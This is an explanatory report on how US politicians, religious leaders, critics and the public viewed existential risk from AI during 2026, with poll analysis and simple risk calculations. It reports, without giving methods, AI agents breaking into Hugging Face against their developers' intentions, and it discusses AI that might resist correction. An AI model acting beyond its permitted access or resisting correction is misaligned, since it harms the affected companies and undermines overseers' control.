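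In Hawley's scenario, everyone is still alive and the AI does what its owners want. He fears that a few people will control the machines too well, which is almost the reverse of loss of control. The caste system he describes would count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overturn it, but it would be bad even if it lasted only a generation.

His position has since broadened. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, a June 2026 op-ed (Hawley, 2026), covers jobs and data centers as well as safety. By then he had sponsored a bill on evaluating AI risks and another on reporting job losses. In September he opened an investigation into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a case of AI acting against its developers' intentions.

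### Religious leaders

Religious warnings often start from the belief that God made humans in his image. On this view, it may be wrong to let a machine take over human work, friendship or judgment, even if nobody is harmed. Someone who believes this can object to superintelligence without any opinion on how likely it is to kill people.

Bannon, a Catholic, argues partly in these terms. The conservative writer Joe Allen told Salon in *Summoning the demon* (2025) that Bannon isn't speaking literally when he compares Elon Musk and other billionaires to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. But Allen thinks Bannon is much more literal when he calls transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, so it is hard to tell how much of the "demon" is metaphor. Musk used the same image for AI in 2014, but without making a theological argument.

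Pope Leo XIV has called AI one of the defining challenges of our time and warned of its effects on ordinary people, according to *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay by Marcus and state lawmakers. Soon after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution, and he linked AI to human dignity, justice and labour. He gave a moral warning in these remarks but did not claim that AI may end humanity. His adviser Benanti signed the superintelligence statement, but that doesn't commit the pope or the Catholic Church to supporting a prohibition.

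Among evangelicals, Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, signed both the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human Declaration. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed the declaration. The declaration opposes AI replacing families, friendships and "faith communities", which gives religious leaders a reason to sign even if they regard talk of extinction as science fiction.

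The Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, publishes The Washington Stand. An article there quotes Robert Maginnis, a fellow of the council, who asks about privacy, employment, autonomy and "the future of human relationships". He calls wariness of AI prudence, not fear. He doesn't mention extinction, though the article begins with it.

### National security

Maginnis is a national security specialist, but the items on his list are ones a pastor might raise. Mullen and Rice have more conventional security careers, and their signatures on the superintelligence statement lend it credibility in Washington. Their signatures don't show whether they fear a rogue AI system, an arms race, or terrorists using chatbots.

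A security argument for a prohibition would roughly be that governments are racing to build superintelligence for military or economic advantage, but if whoever builds it can't control it, the winner is in as much danger as the loser. Both sides would therefore be better off if neither built it, so they should agree to stop. Casar's version is that "no one can win the AI arms race".

If superintelligence could be controlled, the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage, and a country that held back would be taking a serious risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium for this reason. He and Casar both appeal to the safety of Americans, but even if they agreed about China's intentions, they would still disagree about a moratorium, because Casar thinks superintelligence is a greater threat than China.

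Arms control also requires verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody has shown that they could reliably tell whether a data center is training a forbidden model. The comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev supports the claim that rivals can make a deal, but not that they could verify compliance with it.

### Longtermists

Longtermists think that protecting future generations is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. For them, the worst part of extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived later, rather than the deaths of the people alive now. In *The Precipice* (2020), the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong aims would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

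A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose humanity could survive for another million years with eight billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years. The number of future lives is then

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{80} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ trillion}$$

A 0.01% chance of extinction would mean losing ten billion future lives on average, more than the world's present population. Anyone who counts those lives equally with present ones should therefore spend heavily to prevent even very unlikely catastrophes. Many philosophers reject this argument, either because they don't think never being born harms anyone or because they doubt that people can predict how their actions will affect the distant future.

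If the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to act, so one can worry about it without being a longtermist. In another open letter, the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former political leaders, called for "long-view leadership" on existential threats, a phrase compatible with almost any moral theory. The letter had 2,672 signatures when the superintelligence statement had 134,015.

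Longtermism can count against a permanent ban. If superintelligence could one day cure diseases or help people settle other planets, giving it up forever would also be a great loss to future generations. Longtermists and populists disagree most on this point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work helped shape longtermism, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Some of the people who have argued longest that AI could cause extinction therefore belong to the transhumanist tradition, which Hawley blames for the danger.

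### Would they lift the ban for the same reasons?

The incompatible reasons would matter most if the two conditions in the superintelligence statement were ever met, for example if in 2040 almost every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and 75% of the public wanted it.

If computer scientists agreed that superintelligence could be controlled, a longtermist would probably lift the prohibition, perhaps gladly. Van Hollen's argument would also support lifting it if the systems had passed their tests. Sanders's bill would not allow this, because its ban is permanent, though he might change his mind if the technology were publicly owned. Hawley would have more reason to object than before, since a small elite would need a controllable superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Bannon would presumably ask which country had built it. Someone who thinks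 that only God should create minds would still object.

These people can work together for now because they all oppose building superintelligence soon. Political coalitions often work this way, and it isn't dishonest. But support from people with such different views isn't strong evidence that extinction is likely, since several of their reasons for opposing superintelligence would be just as good if the risk of extinction were zero.

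### Is the issue non-partisan?

Organisers often point to the range of signatories as evidence that concern about AI isn't partisan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. This is plausible, but signatories select themselves, and organisers who want to show breadth will look for famous people from both sides. Bannon's and Rice's signatures show that people on both sides can be concerned, but not how common concern is on either side. By autumn 2026, polls found more concern among liberals than conservatives.

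Republican warnings come mostly from people at the edge of the party's leadership, while several Democratic warnings come from people closer to the centre of their party's leadership. Bannon and Beck are influential broadcasters, but neither holds office. Trump and Johnson, who do hold office, have resisted binding rules. Among Democrats, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence.

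Within Congress, shared alarm hasn't produced a shared remedy. The proposals of September 2026 went in different directions.

| Who | What they proposed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | AI that escapes human control |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | A new federal regulator and "kill switches" | AI systems that behave dangerously |
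| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Mandatory testing, and talks with China | Grave harm from an unregulated technology |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with interest from Ted Cruz (Republican) | Testing of models with government experts | Nuclear and biological threats |
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress on AI | Left open |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | An investigation of OpenAI | AI agents that hack other companies |
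| Ten House members from both parties | Laws on oversight, security and transparency | Attacks on critical infrastructure |

Some of these could be combined. Cruz's interest in Klobuchar's bill is a better sign of cooperation than a joint appearance onstage, because it concerns actual legislation. Both parties can also accept testing more easily than a ban, since testing lets the companies continue.

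Disagreement over China is a more serious obstacle. Sanders and Van Hollen want to negotiate with Beijing, and Sanders's plan to stop superintelligence worldwide can't work without China's participation. Bannon wants to cut China off and send its researchers home, which would make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. Sanders and Bannon both came to the assembly to demand regulation, but NPR's reporters saw "little sign of agreement" between them on it.

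Sanders, Khanna and Bannon agree most closely on the need for a federal regulator. Sanders wants a cabinet department, Khanna an agency and Bannon something like the Atomic Energy Commission. But they might want it to do different things. Sanders's department would enforce a permanent ban, while Bannon's commission would supervise an American industry that he wants to keep going.

Votes in Congress will be a better test than signatures of whether concern about AI crosses party lines, because members have to choose a particular remedy and even those who would never sign an open letter have to vote. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. If some Republicans vote for it, that will be stronger evidence of concern in both parties than Bannon's signatures are.

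## Who rejects or discounts the warnings, and why?

People who reject warnings of existential risk from AI include Donald Trump, several venture capitalists and some of the technology industry's fiercest critics on the left. Some think the risk is not real, some think it is small, and others mainly object to the proposed remedies. Many of the arguments against the remedies would apply about as well if the risk were real.

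### Critics of present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that AI is already hurting people and that talk of extinction hides this. Gebru, a computer scientist, and Bender, a linguist, wrote a paper with others on the dangers of language models, and Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over it. Hanna, a sociologist, directs research at the institute Gebru founded.

In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender contrast existing harms with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Their examples in the opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, include wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages.

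The critics argue, roughly, that today's AI is nowhere near having aims of its own, so the extinction scenario is a fantasy, though one that helps AI companies. They say that a firm warning that its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which impresses investors, and that hearings on superintelligence leave legislators less time to address wage theft. According to shewritesai in *Warnings Ignored*, Gebru also argues that if people think of AI as an autonomous superintelligence, those who design, fund and profit from it can avoid responsibility for what it does.

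Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on whether AI could cause extinction. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that low-wage workers, women, Black people and disabled people are already at risk. She argues that waiting for a threat that also affects the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then.

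The best evidence for this position is that existing harms from AI have identifiable victims, while superintelligence has none. For example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in 2020 because facial recognition software had matched his photo to a blurry image of someone else.

This critique divides the left. When Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat in spring 2026, Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), to his "descent into doomerism". Gebru also criticised him that May, arguing that he has absorbed ideas from a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism, according to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026). Sanders shares these critics' distrust of technology billionaires, but he treats the billionaires' warnings as admissions of danger rather than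 as the advertising the critics consider them to be.

The strongest reply is that present harms aren't evidence against future ones, and dealing with the first doesn't remove the need to guard against the second. Whittaker has a good case against anyone who wants to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but most people who fear extinction want to act now, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill low-wage workers too. Attention may be limited, and researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws it away from present harms.

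Events have also weakened the claim that the companies exaggerate what their systems can do. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarming statements were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hacking a company falls far short of ending humanity, but the break-in supports some of the companies' claims about what their systems can do.

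Some critics of the warnings could support many of the same laws as the people who issue them. When Gebru, Bender and two colleagues responded to the 2023 pause letter, they dismissed its long-term fears but asked for transparency about training data. They also asked for companies to be accountable for what they build, much as the letter did.

### Technological optimists and accelerationists

Accelerationists think society should develop AI as fast as it can. The best known of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did.

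Andreessen's argument doesn't address the usual case for the risk, in which a system resists correction because doing so helps it achieve its aims, not because it has an animal's survival instinct. A better argument would be that developers will learn to give AI the right aims, which is at least an open question.

His other argument is that delay kills. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later in 2023, he wrote that slowing AI will cost lives and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The size of this cost matters, and a rough calculation shows when it would outweigh the benefit of a pause. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose AI will cure it completely, and a six-month pause delays the cure by six months. The pause then costs five million lives. It still saves lives on average if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

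$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0625\%$$

or 1 in 1,600. Denise, the invented school secretary who puts the risk at 5%, should support the pause if she thinks it would remove even one eightieth of that risk. Someone who thinks the whole risk is 1 in 30 million should oppose it.

Andreessen's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban like the one Sanders proposes. If the cure were lost forever, ten million more people would die each year, or 400 million in 40 years, which equals the expected deaths from a 5% chance of extinction. This assumes that only superintelligence could find the cure. If a specialised system that the ban doesn't cover could find it, the ban would lead to far fewer deaths.

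David Sacks, another venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that serve a company rather than the public. In October 2025, he called this a strategy "based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

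Sacks has also warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, as Bove (2026) reported in January. In September, he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

His response to Dario Amodei's call to slow down was therefore surprising, because he told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and do it. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow the frontier by themselves. He says they don't need the government to suspend antitrust law so that they can "form a cartel", or to create an approval process for new models. He concedes "I don't see what you see in the lab", supports slowing down if the unreleased models are frightening enough, and doesn't say that the risk is false.

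But a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't. Both companies might prefer to slow down together, but an agreement between rivals to hold back a product may be illegal, so Amodei and other executives have asked for an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. Sacks is right that such an agreement could turn into a cartel. Congress could reduce that danger by allowing companies to agree on testing but not on prices.

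He would rather rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for the damage their products do. Europe has already chosen this approach, with strict rules that start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works poorly for extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, and for other very large accidents. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose only the $1 trillion, so its owners have little financial reason to care about the rest.

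### Limited-government libertarians

Libertarians object mainly to basing laws on forecasts, rather than to any particular forecast. Adam Thierer, a former director of telecommunications studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, made the general case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first show that it does serious harm. He argues that when governments plan for the worst case, they prevent the most beneficial outcomes.

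Applied to existential risk from AI, the argument is that the harm is speculative while the burden of regulation is certain. It is also that regulators know less about the technology than its developers do, and that startups, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers to deal with complicated rules. Thierer also argued in a 2023 study for the R Street Institute that worldwide control of AI could itself be dangerous, since an authority able to stop anyone from training a forbidden model would need enormous power.

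Sanders's bill is good evidence for the libertarians because it defines superintelligence very broadly and sets long prison terms. They can also point to nuclear power. American safety rules helped make reactors expensive, and utilities burned more coal, which kills people every year through air pollution. Economists disagree about how much regulation added to the cost, but the example should worry Steve Bannon and Ro Khanna, who both cite nuclear regulation as a model for AI.

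The argument that safety rules hold back an industry is sometimes too broad, since airlines and drug companies have done well under strict rules. When Sacks mocked Amodei's plans as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, Fortune (2026) replied in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The more serious problem is that waiting for proof of harm works only if people survive the first disaster. Engineers learned to build safer bridges by studying the ones that fell down, but nobody could study an extinction. A libertarian can reply that smaller accidents will come first and give enough warning. Some arguably have. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists intrusions by AI systems that companies have disclosed. It is still fair to call extinction speculative, even though AI agents have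 already broken into other people's computers.

Libertarian principles don't clearly rule out regulation either. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discussed when a state may forbid actions that risk violating other people's rights. If AI developers are imposing even a 1% chance of death on eight billion people who never agreed to it, their work looks like a strong candidate for such a ban. So libertarians who oppose regulation need to argue either that the risk is much smaller than that or that regulation wouldn't reduce it.

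### The Trump administration and China

Trump mainly argues that the United States is ahead of China in AI and would lose its lead if it slowed down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". However, he allowed for some guardrails and said that winning would help deal with AI's risks.

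Trump was blunter two weeks later, after a summit with the Chinese president. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared the fear that "everybody's going to be dead" to predictions about global warming, and called both hoaxes. He didn't want to cooperate with China on AI either, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

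The comparison with global warming appeals to a sensible intuition, that people have often predicted the end of the world and it hasn't come. But few climate scientists predicted that everyone would be dead by now. And people can only look back on predictions of extinction that were wrong, so the record would look the same whether such risks were small or moderately large.

The China argument is better, and it doesn't require the risk to be a hoax. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, Americans might reasonably prefer that an American company build it, even if it is dangerous. The argument's premises are that China wouldn't slow down too, that the United States would lose its lead if it paused, and that the winner could control what it had built. Greg Casar denies the last premise when he claims that nobody can win the race.

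Trump's own claim that the United States leads "by a lot" counts against the second premise. If the lead is 12 months, a six-month pause would still leave six months. A lead is useful partly because it lets the leader take care. Trump could answer that six months would turn into two years, or that Chinese spies would use the time to catch up, but those are objections to a pause that is long or poorly secured.

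The first premise is harder to dismiss. Sacks also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Kommersant's *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества* says agreement is difficult partly because Americans may see limits on AI as a threat to their lead, while the Chinese may see them as an attempt to preserve that lead under the pretext of safety. An expert it cites thinks any agreement would probably be weak and hard to enforce.

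Trump's allies share his priorities, but some are less certain than he is. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI needs some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", but that the country mustn't lose its edge over China and nobody needs to panic. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expected no significant safety legislation before a major incident.

### The White House accord

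On 29 September, three days after the "hoaxes" remark, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
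- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the companies also promise to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quoted behavior fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face.

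The accord is voluntary and, Mascellino reports, creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose their own. An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient with it, as investors have learned from financial scandals. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify" the steps into law later.

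The administration has followed up on the accord. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

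Trump's actions suggest more concern than his remarks do, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax. In June, he had already signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration seems to accept that AI can cause serious harm, at least through hacking, while rejecting anything that would slow American companies down. The accord may also have been a response to voters, because AI had become a major issue before the midterm elections.

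### Do companies warn about AI out of self-interest?

Bender and Sacks both suspect the companies' motives, though they would agree on little else. Bender thinks the warnings help sell AI by making it sound powerful, while Sacks thinks they help the leading companies get rules that burden their rivals.

Self-interest would explain why companies keep building a product they say could kill everyone, and why they prefer rules they help to write. Sacks adds that slowing down may be good business after Hugging Face, since customers dislike models that act without permission and a damaging cyberattack could lead to expensive lawsuits. But this explanation depends on models really acting without permission, which is part of the warnings.

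He also proposed testing the companies' motives by seeing whether they would slow down without getting the regulation they wanted. Slowing down would earn them goodwill, while refusing would show everyone that they had been after regulatory capture. Amodei later decided to delay Anthropic's next big training run, which is slight evidence that he is sincere, though the delay may last only six weeks and the company may have had other reasons for it.

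Suppose the suspicion is entirely correct, and the companies would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous. It still doesn't follow that AI is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{warning if the danger is real})}{P(\text{warning if it is not})}$$

If a company would warn whether or not the danger is real, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the danger is real should still think the chance is 5%. The suspicion is a reason to ignore the companies' warnings, but not to lower one's estimate below what it would have been without them.

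Some warnings are harder to dismiss as self-interested. Alan Turing discussed machines taking control decades before there was an AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, who trained AI models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, resigned on 9 September 2026. Kommersant reports that he no longer wanted to take part in an irresponsible race and accused the companies of playing with people's lives. A wish to sell AI or burden rivals doesn't explain why someone would quit and attack the whole industry.

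If such a warning is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, someone who starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) should move to about 14% (3 to 19). The factor of three is invented and may be too high. AI companies employ thousands of people, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if there were nothing to fear, and the thousands who stay get far less attention. Former employees and academics can also have interests of their own. Andreessen has pointed out that some people receive salaries or grants for warning about AI, and Nate Soares has a book to sell. But Andreessen and Sacks have made their careers as technology investors, so anyone who dismisses Soares for having a financial interest should dismiss them too.

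Regulatory capture also doesn't explain concern among the companies that stricter rules would burden. Sacks doesn't count Meta as a leader at the frontier, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in September that alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) could become the limit on how far the company scales up its models. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as calling alignment fundamental to Meta's plans. He may be thinking more of reliable products than of extinction.

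### False, small or badly handled?

Most of these people make more than one claim, often in the same speech. The table separates their views of the risk from their objections to the remedy.

| Who | The risk of extinction | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender | False ("imagined") | Regulate present harms instead |
| Meredith Whittaker | Doesn't need to decide | Help the people AI is already harming |
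| Marc Andreessen | False (a category error) | Slowing AI costs lives |
| David Sacks | Exaggerated, but he can't see inside the labs | Companies can slow down voluntarily, and liability law can do the rest |
| Adam Thierer | Unproven | Broad regulation does more harm than good |
| Donald Trump | "Won't happen", though AI has some risks | Slowing down helps China |
| Mike Johnson | AI could "run away" without safety measures | A moratorium helps China |

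Only Hanna, Bender and Andreessen clearly deny the risk, though Trump sometimes does. An objection to a remedy is not evidence about the size of the risk. If a treaty to stop superintelligence can't be enforced, the danger is no smaller, and people might have more reason to worry. Someone can also accept a 5% risk without supporting Sanders's bill. Denise, for example, could think that 20 years in prison is absurd, or that the ban would only move the research to China.

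Polls about a pause can also conflate these claims, since someone who opposes a pause may think AI is harmless, or may be very afraid of it but even more afraid of China.

The distinction also helps predict who might change their mind. Another AI break-in would count against the view that companies make up their systems' abilities, but Trump could treat it as one more reason to stay ahead of China. A treaty that inspectors could verify would remove Johnson's main objection to a moratorium, but not Bender's.

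## Why do many people think the risk is real but not near?

Few Americans expect AI to end humanity within ten years, but many more think it could happen eventually, partly because fifty years leave more time for a disaster than ten do. People may also expect AI to improve slowly, expect to have time to correct mistakes, or care more about harms they can already see. AI progress in 2026 makes slow improvement hard to believe and gives some reason to doubt that there will be time to correct mistakes, but it hardly affects how people weigh present harms against distant ones.

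### Answers with and without a deadline

The best comparison is from April 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. It found that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. For both periods, most people thought it slightly likely at most. A YouGov poll that month set no deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. The two polls used different answer scales, so the exact size of the difference between 22% and 44% means little.

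YouGov also asked how likely the human race is to end from any cause. Within a decade, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely, and within a millennium, 51% did. These shares are oddly close, given that a millennium is 100 times as long as a decade. If someone sees an even chance of extinction over a thousand years and thinks every year is equally dangerous, the chance for one decade is about 0.7%, which hardly anyone would call "somewhat likely". Some respondents may expect the next decade to be unusually dangerous, which is reasonable if they are thinking of nuclear weapons, but others probably paid little attention to the time periods.

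Among people under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The gap was smaller when people were asked about longer periods, so part of the age difference in fear of extinction is a disagreement about timing.

Pollsters seem to have asked the public few questions with deadlines since then, although specialists now argue about short timelines. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade when he supported Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew over 110 million views. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Polls about whether AI will destroy humanity "someday" can't show how many people agree with his estimate.

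### Where does AI rank among threats to humanity?

AI ranked fifth among possible causes of human extinction in YouGov surveys of Americans in both 2023 and 2025. The 2023 ranking is based on the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause. In August 2025, YouGov instead asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three most likely causes from a list of 11.

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned, April 2023 | Among up to three picks, August 2025 |
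|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| World war | 66% | Not listed |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI (in 2025, "robots / artificial intelligence") | 46% | 16% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | Not listed |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

In 2023 people could say they were concerned about all nine causes, and one in ten did. With only three picks, they had to weigh AI against threats such as nuclear war, so the fall from 46% to 16% doesn't mean that people stopped worrying about AI. Even fewer choose AI when they can pick only one cause. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats, while 42% chose nuclear war.

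Because causes compete for a limited number of picks, these lists are also a poor guide to how the parties differ on AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The 6-point gap on AI could also be due to chance, given the size of the two groups.

Questions about one cause at a time have the opposite problem, because naming a cause seems to make people more worried. Early in the 2023 poll, before anyone had seen the list, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be worried about humanity ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more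 convincing than a general one that includes it.

AI's middling rank may partly reflect timing, since nuclear weapons already exist and pandemics have already killed millions, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. But people don't seem to rank threats mainly by how likely they are in the near future. Asteroids ranked above AI in 2025, perhaps because people know what happened to the dinosaurs, even though Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at about one in ten for AI and about one in a million for asteroids and comets.

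### How much risk belongs to the next ten years?

An asteroid is about as likely to hit the Earth this year as in any other year. If the risk from AI worked like this, a serious long-term danger would look small over a decade. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity over 50 years, with the same risk every year, must put the yearly risk at

$$1 - 0.9^{1/50} = 0.0021$$

or about 0.2%. Over ten years, this comes to

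$$1 - 0.9^{10/50} = 0.021$$

or about 2%. Even a person who gives humanity only an even chance of surviving the next 50 years would put the risk over ten years at 13%, and might well call that "slightly likely".

So the drop from 22% to 9% in 2023 doesn't show that people expected the danger to come late. If anything, I would have expected a larger drop.

About two in five of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years thought the same about the next 10, assuming that everyone who thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years also thought so for 50. If "moderately likely" means at least a 30% chance and the yearly risk is constant, their 10-year answer implies at least an 83% chance of extinction over 50 years. More likely, they expected the danger to come early or didn't distinguish much between the two periods.

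A constant rate suits AI badly, because the basic argument for the risk depends on somebody building a superintelligence. Before that happens the risk might be close to zero, and afterwards it might be high. As a simple model, take it as certain that superintelligence will arrive within 50 years, and suppose there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone as soon as it arrives and no danger at any other time. Then

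$$\text{risk within ten years} = 10\% \times P(\text{superintelligence within ten years})$$

| Chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years | Risk over ten years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |

The 20% row gives the same result as the constant rate. Someone who then learns that AI is improving much faster than expected could raise their estimate of the risk for the next decade from 2% to 9% without thinking superintelligence any more dangerous than before. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is 30 years away can, without contradiction, put the risk at 10% and feel quite safe for now.

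The model leaves out the possibility that an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

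| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the median expert forecast, the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe under slow progress is about 0.02% until 2030 and more than doubles after that, so the danger is real but not near. Under rapid progress, the yearly risk is already about 0.2% before 2030 and stays there until 2050. Compared with slow progress, rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely this century and more than 12 times as likely by 2030. The yearly rates are rough, because the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another.

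### Do people expect AI to improve slowly?

The public expects much slower AI progress than experts and superforecasters do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey that asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

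The same people forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the public's median forecast was 3 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours.

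The public's two forecasts also imply very different rates of progress. The first has the length of task doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months. The second has it reaching 8 hours only in 2037, which is just 1.4 more doublings, so each would take more than seven years. Few respondents can have had a clear idea of what this test measures, and they may have chosen 2037 because it sounded like a sensible distance into the future.

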